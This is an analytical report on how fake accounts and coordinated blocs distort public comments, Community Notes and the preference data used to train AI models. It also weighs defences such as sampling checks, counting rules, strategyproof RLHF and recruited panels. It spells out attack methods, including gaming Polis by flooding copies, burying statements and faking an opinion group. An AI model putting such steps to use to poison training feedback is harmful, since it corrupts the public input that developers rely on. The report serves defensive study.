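Federal agencies commonly accept anonymous comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, explained in *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify the names they give. This fits the rule that agencies weigh comments by their content.

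Agencies have mostly checked only whether commenters are human. Revesz, who then headed the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in 2024 that Regulations.gov used Google's reCAPTCHA for this purpose. ACUS recommends such tools and distinguishes them from technology that forces commenters to prove their identities. At a 2020 event covered in Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam*, Google's head of global regulatory affairs said that the tools address only bots and that fraud by humans is the hardest kind to monitor. The verification duty in the House bill, H.R. 9643, likewise covers only whether commenters are human.

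ACUS deals with stolen names after the fact. It recommends that agencies let people report comments falsely filed under their names, even after the deadline, and request removal of the comment or just the name. An agency that relies on a comment it knows is falsely attributed should say so and publish an anonymous version. This keeps the argument on the record and protects the person whose name was stolen. But reporting helps only people who discover the comment, and few people search government dockets for their own names.

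GAO has not asked agencies to verify commenters' identities. After finding that many comments had doubtful sources, GAO recommended in *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) that agencies explain the limits of their comment data to the public. Agencies have since made changes in response to all ten recommendations. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division now state that they do not independently verify identities.

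*Tax Regulations* (July 2026), another GAO report, covers the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It describes a proposed rule on digital assets that drew 44,821 posted comments and one on clean hydrogen that drew 29,989. Some commenters on the digital assets rule said they had used AI. Others complained that their own concerns would be harder for officials to hear because people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written letters.

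IRS officials told GAO that they had no way to identify comments written with AI, and that they had to consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI had written it. The agency had enough staff at the time, and the volume did not substantially delay either rule. This account is milder than Cohn's press report, which described an overwhelmed agency. GAO recommended that the IRS set procedures for identifying and handling mass comments, including AI-assisted ones, and still lists that recommendation as open.

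A real taxpayer can use AI to write a letter, so checking identities would not solve the problem that the IRS described. SB 1159, a California bill introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and would make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public", according to Planning Magazine. But officials would still need a way to tell whether a person or a program had sent a letter.

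### Asking a sample afterwards

An organiser can accept submissions without checking everyone at entry, then contact a random sample of the people named on them. *Did you say that?* (regreport.info, 2019) reports that in 2019 GAO conducted a survey it called unprecedented, emailing more than 10,000 randomly selected commenters to ask whether they had submitted the comments filed under their names.

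At each of the ten agencies in the study, between 48% and 87% of commenters with email addresses confirmed their comments, and between 5% and 30% said they had not made them. The margins of error were nine percentage points or less. At the agency with the lowest confirmation rate, at least a fifth of people seem to have neither confirmed nor denied. Poor memory may explain some of these cases and some of the denials, since the comments dated from rulemakings between 2013 and 2017.

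These figures are the best available evidence that false attribution extends beyond a few famous dockets. But they cover only comments with an email address, and most comments at eight of the ten agencies had none.

A follow-up survey that asks people whether they wrote a comment relies on contact details supplied by whoever filed it. A stranger whose name and real email address were used can deny writing the comment, but an attacker who gave a mailbox they control can reply "yes". The survey can therefore detect stolen identities more easily than invented ones. To catch both, the organiser would need contact details from another source.

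A small random sample of accounts will still usually include a member of a large bloc. If 500 of 10,000 accounts belong to a bloc, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. If the bloc has only 40 accounts, the chance falls to 33%. A bloc that small has little effect if its labels are spread across the whole dataset, but it could have a large effect on a single topic, so a developer should sample separately within sensitive topics. If 40 of the 400 accounts that judged medicine doses belong to a bloc, a random sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

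A check that includes a member must also expose them. For paid raters, a vendor could hold a video call in which the account owner shows the original identity document and answers questions about recent work. This would catch many people using rented accounts, but not an owner who personally follows an organiser's instructions.

Checking a sample also shows roughly how many submissions are false, but not which ones outside the sample. If 10% of the sample fails, the developer has to check everyone else in the batch, discard the whole batch or accept the damage. Checks at entry avoid this problem, but they burden every honest participant, and an attacker has to defeat them only once per account. Developers can combine the two by using a light check at entry and keeping new labels out of training until the follow-up check is complete.

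The other difficulty is getting replies, as the South Coast air district found. An agency cannot compel the public to answer, and silence may mean only that someone missed the email. A vendor can require paid raters to reply before giving them more work, so their silence is more informative.

### What strict checks cost

Some people cannot pass a document check. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identification. Refugees are especially likely to have trouble obtaining or keeping a credential, and a hostile government could deny one to dissidents.

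Some people could pass an identity check but would rather not take one, such as an employee who wants to criticise a rule that benefits their employer, or a patient who wants to describe an illness. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". A personhood credential would help because it conceals the holder's name, but only if people believe that it does. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may stay silent for fear that their words will be linked to them.

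Stored identity data can also leak. People can replace a stolen password, but not their irises. World says it keeps the Orb's images on the user's phone, which reduces the risk from a central breach. Regulators have still objected to how World collects the images. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data gathered there, and the Philippine privacy regulator told it to stop processing data. Both found that offering people cryptocurrency had undermined their consent.

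Driving away honest people can make the result less accurate as well as less fair. Suppose 1,000 honest people prefer answer A by 60 to 40, and a strict identity check drives away 30% of A's supporters but only 10% of B's. That leaves 420 people for A and 360 for B, so A's share falls to 54%. Without the check, a bloc would have to submit about 10% of all labels, all for B, to lower A's share by the same amount.

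An Orb requirement could skew participation badly in the United States. Axios reported 17.9 million World ID sign-ups worldwide in April 2026, about 1.1 million of them in North America. Even if all of those were Orb scans in the United States and Canada, they would amount to about 0.3% of the two countries' combined population. World built its early user base by giving cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan, so its users probably differ from the general public.

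Lighter checks are easier to justify for open consultations. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, suggests asking for a postcode, because fear of data leaks discourages some people from commenting. Anyone can type a false postcode, so this adds little protection against a deliberate attack, but it helps officials notice when honest respondents are from outside the area.

### Asking more of paid raters

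Developers can fairly ask more of the raters they pay than governments can ask of the public. Raters apply for a job, and the vendor already needs their tax and payment details. If they refuse a check, they lose one source of income, while a member of the public may lose the chance to influence a law that binds them. Developers also have more reason to ask, since the value of a preference label depends on who gave it.

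Raters who depend on the income may have little real choice about handing over a face scan, even though they are free to refuse. The privacy group noyb has already challenged Outlier's biometric checks, and the rulings against World show that regulators may not accept consent that people give in return for money.

A proportionate system would check an identity document at hiring, repeat live checks at unpredictable times, and follow up with a random sample of raters by video. The vendor could keep the documents and give the developer only a permanent number for each rater, so the developer could trace every label to one account without learning anyone's name. Raters who fail a check should be able to appeal before they lose their pay, because poor cameras, changed appearances and expired documents can make honest people fail.

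Most chatbot users would stop rating answers if they had to show a passport first. A developer could instead let everyone rate answers, use unverified ratings only to spot possible problems, and require a personhood credential from users who want their ratings to count in training. The developer would then have to check whether users with credentials prefer the same answers as other users.

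## Counting rules that limit the gain from extra identities

A developer that cannot keep out every fake account can still change how it counts labels. Several counting rules reduce what extra accounts can achieve, though they usually disadvantage honest raters somewhat.

We can compare them using the earlier example of two condolence messages, in which 100 honest raters prefer the short, plain answer A to the longer, warmer answer B by 60 to 40. Someone then opens 30 more accounts and votes for B with each, so B wins 70 to 60.

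### Counting a group as less than its members

If account records or matching answers suggest that the 30 accounts belong together, the developer can count the group as one vote, or as the square root of its size, which is about 5.5 votes.

| How the 30 accounts count | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| As one vote | 60 | 41 | 0.38 |
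| As √30 votes | 60 | 45.5 | 0.28 |
| As 30 votes | 60 | 70 | −0.15 |

A wins under either group rule. A tie would take 20 extra accounts with ordinary counting, but 400 with the square-root rule if the developer links them all. If the 30 accounts pass as six unrelated groups of five, the square-root rule gives them 6 × √5 ≈ 13.4 votes. If the developer links none of them, they keep all 30 votes.

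Now suppose the 30 votes come from members of an association of grief counsellors. Each of them read both messages and honestly preferred B, so B should win 70–60. But people with the same training can look like a bloc in rating data. If the developer counts them as one vote, A wins 60–41, and 29 people lose their votes because they agree with their colleagues. The square-root rule counts their 30 votes as about 5.5, so A still wins.

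Any rule that uses only the votes has this problem, because it must treat identical sets of votes the same way. When the totals are 60 and 70, A should win if the 30 are copies and B should win if they are people, so a rule that always picks the same winner is wrong in one of the two cases. Choosing at random does not solve this. If the rule picks A with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q when the 30 are copies and q when they are people. The lowest error rate it can guarantee in both cases is one half, at q = 1/2.

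To do better, the developer needs evidence from outside the votes, such as payment records or interviews. Suppose that evidence makes it 80% likely that one person controls all 30 accounts. The expected number of people behind them is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8, and counting the group as 6.8 votes gives a result of 60–46.8. The square-root rule gives the group a similar weight without any such evidence. Using it amounts to assuming, whatever the developer knows about the raters, that a group of 30 is about 85% likely to be one person and a group of four about 67% likely. On a question of taste, where Mendelson's point about the value of numbers applies, such a rule could discard a lot of information.

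### Caps and random assignment

A cap limits how many labels one account can contribute, and it works even if the developer has not detected a group. Suppose the 130 votes are labels on several condolence messages, and each honest rater supplied one. If three accounts supplied the 30 extra labels, ten each, then under a cap of two per account only six count, and A wins 60–46. If 30 accounts supplied one each, the cap removes nothing and B still wins 70–60. A cap is therefore useful only when accounts are hard to get, because an attacker with enough accounts can stay under it.

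The developer should set caps for each topic as well as overall. Otherwise, an account limited to 500 labels could use them all on medicine doses. But a topic cap discards expert work. If a pharmacist labels 400 answers about doses and the cap is 20, the developer ignores 380 labels that may be among its best on the subject.

Random assignment stops a bloc from choosing which messages it judges. Suppose the developer has 10,000 honest raters who split 60–40, plus 30 false accounts, and picks 100 accounts at random to judge the two messages. On average, the sample includes only 0.3 false accounts, and the expected result is 59.8–40.2. If the pool contains only the original 130 accounts, random assignment does not help, because the false accounts still supply 23% of the labels on average.

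Random assignment is fairer to the counsellors than group weighting. In a pool of 10,030, they also supply 0.3 votes on average, their proper share. They lose only the extra influence they would have gained by all choosing to answer the same question.

### Medians and trimmed averages

Medians and trimmed averages limit the effect of extreme values. A trimmed average discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

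Neither method prevents B from winning in the running example. If a vote for A is 0 and a vote for B is 1, the median of the 130 votes is 1, so B wins. Trimming 30 votes from each end removes 30 votes for B and 30 honest votes for A, so B still wins 40–30. When raters choose between only two answers, both methods give the same winner as a majority vote. The 30 accounts are 23% of the total, which is above the 16.7% needed to overturn a 60–40 split.

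The median and the trimmed average are more useful when raters give numbers. Suppose the developer asks how many words a condolence message should have, and 100 honest answers are spread evenly between 40 and 80, with an average of 60. If 30 extra identities all answer 500, the ordinary average rises to about 162, but the median rises only to about 66. The trimmed average is also about 66 if the developer discards the 30 lowest and 30 highest answers.

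The median stays within the range of honest answers as long as fewer than half the raters are false. An average that drops the highest and lowest 25% of answers stays within that range with up to 25% false raters. A single extreme answer can move an ordinary average any distance. The median can still move a long way within the honest range, and a bloc of just under half the raters could push it to 80 words.

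If 30 real counsellors wanted 500-word messages, the median would still be 66. The median protects against extreme answers because it does not depend on how far they are from the middle, even when people have good reasons for giving them.

### Voting rules that make extra names useless

A stricter approach is to use a false-name-proof voting rule, under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes under other identities. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that all such rules that treat the options alike and never make people worse off for voting have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins, and if voters disagree, the rule flips a coin.

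With only answers A and B, a 60–40 vote for A leads to a coin flip. If 30 copies then vote for B, B leads 70–60, and the result is still a coin flip. The copies gain nothing, but the honest raters' votes don't affect the result either. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that even a vote of 100 to 1 ends in a coin flip.

They then consider what happens when extra votes cost something. Let c be the cost of one extra vote, as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If both answers have at least one vote, the false-name-proof rule that follows the majority most closely chooses A with probability

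P(A) = 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B)

If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0, the rule uses 1 or 0.

With c = 0.02, A wins a 60–40 vote 90% of the time. Suppose one of B's 40 supporters adds the 30 extra votes. B's chance of winning rises from 10% to 70%, a gain worth 0.6. But the 30 votes cost 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, so the attacker makes no profit. If the 30 voters are real counsellors, this protection works against them, because their honest 70–60 majority wins only 70% of the time.

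How often the rule chooses the majority's answer depends on the price of an account and the value of winning. If an account costs $25 and winning is worth $1,000, a 60–40 lead always wins. If winning is worth $100,000, the same lead wins only 50.5% of the time. Having more voters helps because the lead usually grows with their number. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the chance of choosing the majority's answer approaches 100% as the number of voters increases.

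That result assumes that attackers act alone. If supporters of the same answer can share the cost of extra votes, for example through a trade group that pays for false accounts on its members' behalf, the rule has to favor the majority much less. Under Wagman and Conitzer's best rule for this case, with c = 0.02, A wins a 60–40 vote only about 50.8% of the time. A larger electorate barely changes this, because A's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the votes instead of the difference.

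### Training methods that discourage lying

A rater can also distort the result with a single account by misreporting their preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

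One of their examples, restated here with condolence messages, has two raters choosing between two messages. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. The first message scores 1/2 on both qualities, and the second scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first message wins with a total value of 1, against 3/4 for the second. But if the rater who likes brevity also pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, the first message's reported total falls to 1/2 and the second message wins. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

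Preventing this completely can greatly reduce accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit to the raters, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which in this setting leaves only rules that always follow the same voter and rules that always choose between the same two options. The 1% is a worst case, and the loss on ordinary data could be much smaller.

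They propose a compromise that only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, as weights on features such as brevity and warmth, and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons from each rater. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and the loss in average benefit is at most

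√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each rater must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The guarantees also assume that the features combine linearly and that the model can produce any mix of them.

None of this stops someone from posing as 30 raters, because the method assumes the k raters are separate people. In the running example, 60 of the estimates would favour A and 70 would favour B, so the median would favour B. Majority voting between two answers has the same weakness: it is strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the answer they like less, but people can still gain by voting twice.

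### Copied answers and copied raters

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a training method designed to be robust to near-duplicate answers, such as two responses that differ by one synonym. These answers are the "clones" in the title, which could be mistaken for the fake identities used in sybil attacks. The term comes from voting theory, where a clone is a candidate almost identical to another.

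Copied answers can change the result without any extra raters. When a dataset covers all pairs of answers equally, standard training ranks each answer by its average win rate against the others. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 70%, while B beats C in 85%. A averages 65% and B averages 62.5%, so A ranks first. If someone adds a near-copy of C, A's average rises to 66.7% but B's rises to 70%. B now ranks first because its strong record against C counts twice.

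The proposed method gives less weight to answers that resemble others. If C and its copy each count half, the averages return to 65% and 62.5%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-duplicates cannot greatly change the scores their method learns. In a small test with language models as raters, copied answers affected the method much less than they affected standard training.

In the condolence example, however, the two answers are different, so there is nothing to reweight and B still wins 70–60. The method receives no information about who the raters are. Its guarantee also assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, and the 30 false accounts would make them differ.

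The paper's claim that methods robust to near-duplicates will also resist "adversarial manipulation" could confuse readers, because it holds for an attacker who fills a dataset with similar answers but not for one who fills it with fake raters. The method could therefore help a developer that lets outsiders write the answers.

### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Another kind of rule depends on agreement between opposing groups. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system, where a note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

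Suppose past ratings divide the 100 honest raters into two camps of 50, and an answer must win in both to pass. Without the copies, A wins 30–20 in each camp and passes. If all 30 copies look like members of the first camp, B wins there 50–30, but A still wins 30–20 in the second, so the copies block A but don't get B through. If 15 copies pose as members of each camp, B wins 35–30 in both and passes. Real counsellors who all belonged to one camp could not get B through either, even though they were part of an honest majority.

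X estimates viewpoints from the ratings instead of assigning people to camps. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts it as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous rater u tends to be, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. The note's helpfulness after accounting for these other terms is i_n. The software finds the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. This method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a large table of ratings using a few numbers for each row and column.

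In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) compare scoring a note to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line's height at the centre gives i_n. Suppose 80 raters at −0.5 give a note 1 and 20 raters at +0.5 give it 0. The average rating is 0.8, but the line's height at the centre is 0.5, ignoring the penalty and the raters' generosity. Another 800 ratings of 1 from raters at −0.5 would not change that height. The line's slope gives f_n, and a steep slope means the note appeals mainly to one side. To appear on X, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

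This protection reduces the system's speed and coverage. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.5 after the model adjusts for viewpoint and generosity therefore needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

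### Can coordinated accounts fake agreement?

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied how one party could use accounts that pose as both sides. This is possible because the model infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In simulations on X's public data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings were enough to push 27–32% of the notes below the helpfulness threshold over it. The share was at most 10.7% for notes with below-median scores and zero for notes that X's model already scored as unhelpful, so the attack works best on middling notes.

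The estimated cost was about $30 per note, mainly for accounts with verified phone numbers. But the test covered only the core model, and X has other defences. X looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires helpful ratings from both sides, although accounts that already pose as both sides can easily supply those.

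X has since added a defence that asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and holds the note back if their ratings give it a much lower score than the full set of ratings does. If X asks 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, which raises the estimated cost to about $3,000 per note. This works because X knows which raters it chose and which chose themselves, and the votes alone do not show this.

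An attacker who only wants to block a note has an easier task. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. A coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, even without coordinating, every note the system published was unhelpful. X's code normally removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but these raters had shifted the verdicts enough to escape removal.

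The 12% figure depends on how the simulated raters behave, so it may not hold on the live site. But even when all the simulated raters were honest, the system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under realistic rating patterns.

Protecting notes on X from being blocked can also make false agreement easier to create. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the ratings behind it are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X has already published, and if the note could survive one additional strongly opposing rating. When Laprevotte added this rule to X's system in tests, the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%, but the share that five accounts could get published rose from 4.0% to 17.7%.

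At least one small group has also tried to suppress notes in practice. The publication Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect tweets posted by Conservative Party accounts. The five accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets, and notes on 84 tweets disappeared at a higher rate than usual. Indicator could not tell who ran the five accounts. Some of the accounts' objections were correct, so some of the notes might have disappeared anyway.

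The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that Community Notes assumes raters are independent and act in good faith. It recommends excluding countries where networks have repeatedly used large numbers of coordinated accounts to spread deceptive information. This approach also relies on outside evidence, but it prevents honest users in those countries from using the system.

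AI developers could apply a similar model to preference labels. It would suit questions such as whether an explanation of a disputed policy seems fair to both sides. It would work less well for condolence messages, where two groups may have different tastes, so neither answer would pass. The developer would then have to leave the pair out of training or let users choose the style.

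## Recruited samples and open calls in public input on AI behaviour

Anyone may answer an open call, so its counting rules have to work with the votes of whoever turns up. An organiser can instead choose the voters in advance by inviting a recruited sample. This resists volume attacks because nobody can get more seats by submitting more. As with random assignment of raters, extra accounts also help an attacker little. Someone who controls 400 of the 100,000 accounts on a panel can expect about two of 500 invitations, whereas all 400 could vote in an open call.

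### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental organisation that runs public consultations on AI, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they trained a model on the result. Their training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare answers against a written list of principles called a constitution, so one sentence in that list can affect a very large number of comparisons.

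For Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The project team screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The team assumed that the filter would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but 42% had not, so it may have excluded a large part of the public. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the intended sample as only "roughly representative".

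Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could add their own after voting on 30, a requirement that reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The paper reports an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement.

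Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or unintelligible. They also removed some clear proposals that a constitution could not put into practice, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

The paper's map of opinion groups shows 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the sample. The main text does not explain the difference. It may be harmless, for example if some people joined again on a second device, but an organiser worried about fake identities should be able to explain it.

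### How Polis finds consensus

The team used a modified version of Polis, open-source software that governments in Taiwan, Finland and Britain have used for consultations. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Polis*.

Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

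The software then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together. K-means clustering then divides them into groups by assigning each person to the nearest of several centres, moving each centre to the middle of its group, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and chooses the number that makes the groups most distinct.

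For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

P(agree) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's group-aware consensus score, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72. If one group almost unanimously rejects a statement, the score is close to zero, however large the other group is. Like Community Notes, the score rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

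Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach only if estimated agreement was at least 72.3% in each of the two groups. The 708 people in the larger group therefore could not have passed a statement that most of the 386 in the smaller group opposed. This made the test stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

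### From statements to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

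The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. On a general knowledge test, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6% and the standard model 85.2%. The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. According to the text, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The results table labels the same measure "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but the difference is small either way.

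None of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train a model on rules from the public without making it much less capable, but weaker evidence that the model will follow those rules.

### Where false accounts could act on Polis

Anthropic's participants came from a survey company, but organisers often share a Polis link openly. *What we think about Polis*, a post from the rival platform Agora, warns that one person could create several identities using multiple devices or services that disguise an internet connection. In The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis*, Polis's maintainers acknowledge that people can game the system in multiple ways. They say many of these would be "trivial to detect" in the data, but avoid details that might help attackers. Small and colleagues' formulas suggest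 what some of these methods could be.

One is to flood the conversation with near-identical statements. Polis picks the next statement for each person at random, but gives some statements more weight. If we leave out a term for how strongly a statement separates people on the map, the weight after n votes is

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + 2^(3 − n/5))]²

A new statement has a weight of (0.5 × 0.5 × 9)², or about 5.1. A statement with 70 agrees, 20 disagrees and 10 passes has a weight of about 0.39, so a participant is about 13 times as likely to see the new one next. Someone who keeps adding reworded copies of one statement could therefore take up much of other participants' time.

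The copies would also distort the map. People tend to vote the same way on all of them, so 20 copies can produce about 20 times as much variation in a single direction as one unrelated statement. Polis might then divide people mainly by their opinion on that one question. Moderators can prevent this by rejecting copies before participants see them. According to The Computational Democracy Project, statements need prior approval by default.

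False accounts could also bury a statement before many people see it. If a bloc of them casts the first 20 votes, all disagreeing, the statement's weight falls to about 0.004. If 20 honest people had voted instead, with 14 agreeing, 4 disagreeing and 2 passing, the weight would be about 0.78. The bloc therefore makes other participants roughly 180 times less likely to see the statement next.

Attackers may do the most damage by creating a false opinion group. Suppose 600 honest people form two groups of 300, and 90% of each group agree that the AI should admit when it is unsure. The statement scores 0.81. Then 60 accounts vote against it and vote alike on everything else. If Polis treats them as a third group, their estimated agreement is 1/62 and the score falls to 0.01, although 82% of all participants still agree. If Polis puts them in one of the honest groups instead, the score falls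 to 0.67, which is below the cutoff Anthropic used.

Creating a false consensus takes many more accounts than blocking the popular statement, which takes 35 even if they do not form a group of their own. If 90% of one group but 40% of the other support a statement, an attacker needs about 630 accounts that Polis places in the second group to lift the statement over that cutoff.

The Computational Democracy Project says that many people from one opinion camp taking part is not gaming the system, and that their participation is extremely valuable. The consensus score supports this view, because a camp gains no extra weight by being larger. But this also means that a group of 60 can block a statement as effectively as a group of 6,000, so it is more important to know whether the 60 are real people.

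Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected voting records from 271 Polis conversations and excluded two over concerns about vote integrity. The low number of exclusions is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the published records are anonymous and might not show a careful attack. Gelauff advises organisers to clean the data and analyse it again after a conversation closes. Removing false accounts from the final report would not be enough, since those accounts may have changed how Polis grouped everyone else.

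### OpenAI's rankings and Taiwan's assemblies

For its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI chose, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for judging the answers.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

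OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, so their rankings influenced the written rules only through OpenAI's interpretation.

Taiwan's government joined CIP's Alignment Assemblies project in May 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies*. For an online assembly in March 2024, it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers chose participants from the respondents to match the population by age, gender and residence, according to the Ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run the event, reports that 447 people met in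 small groups to discuss how large platforms should use AI against false information.

Not all participants were chosen at random. Twelve of the 44 groups were made up of people who worked in digital industries, and the plan was to recruit some of them through companies and social networks. An employer could have encouraged its staff to apply, but the organisers kept these participants in separate groups.

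The assembly was meant to guide AI regulation and testing, and its results were not used directly to train a model. In April 2024, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting models to a government evaluation centre. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that more than 85% of an assembly's members were happy with a package of policies and that rules on advertisements became law two months later. Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. The fall may have had other causes, such as changes in policing or in the scammers' methods.

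More recent exercises also recruit their participants. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruits people for its Global Dialogues through Prolific, and its research director, Zarinah Agnew, says the answers serve as a standard for evaluating models. The dialogue CIP published in August 2026 involved 1,103 people in 69 countries. In October it described an evaluation of how models handle free expression, built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. Developers could use such evaluations to choose between models, even if the answers never entered a training set.

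Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. The sample was large enough to show that job loss was the most common fear in every state. But a developer cannot tell from people's fears which answer its model should give.

### What can still go wrong in a recruited sample

A sample recruited from a commercial panel can include the panel's false accounts, and a coordinated group in the sample shifts the result just as it would with preference labels. Quotas can also help dishonest participants, because when the organiser is short of older men from rural areas, an account that claims to belong to one is more likely to be invited.

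Even when a panel matches the population by age and income, the people who choose to join may also think differently from others of the same age and income. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Participants at a workshop Dai ran were unsure how this rate affects who takes part.

Low response rates cause a similar problem and also make a sample easier to infiltrate. Only 0.9% of the text messages in Taiwan produced a valid reply. Suppose an attacker had controlled another 200 of the numbers that received a message and replied from all of them. The attacker would have had 0.1% of the numbers but 10% of the replies, and would have won about 45 of the 447 seats on average. If everyone invited had replied, the attacker would have won less than one seat on average.

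Even so, random selection makes the attack expensive. In a country with 20 million phone numbers, the attacker would need about 20,000 of them to expect 200 invitations. That is more than 400 numbers for each seat, compared with one number per vote in an open poll that checks phone numbers.

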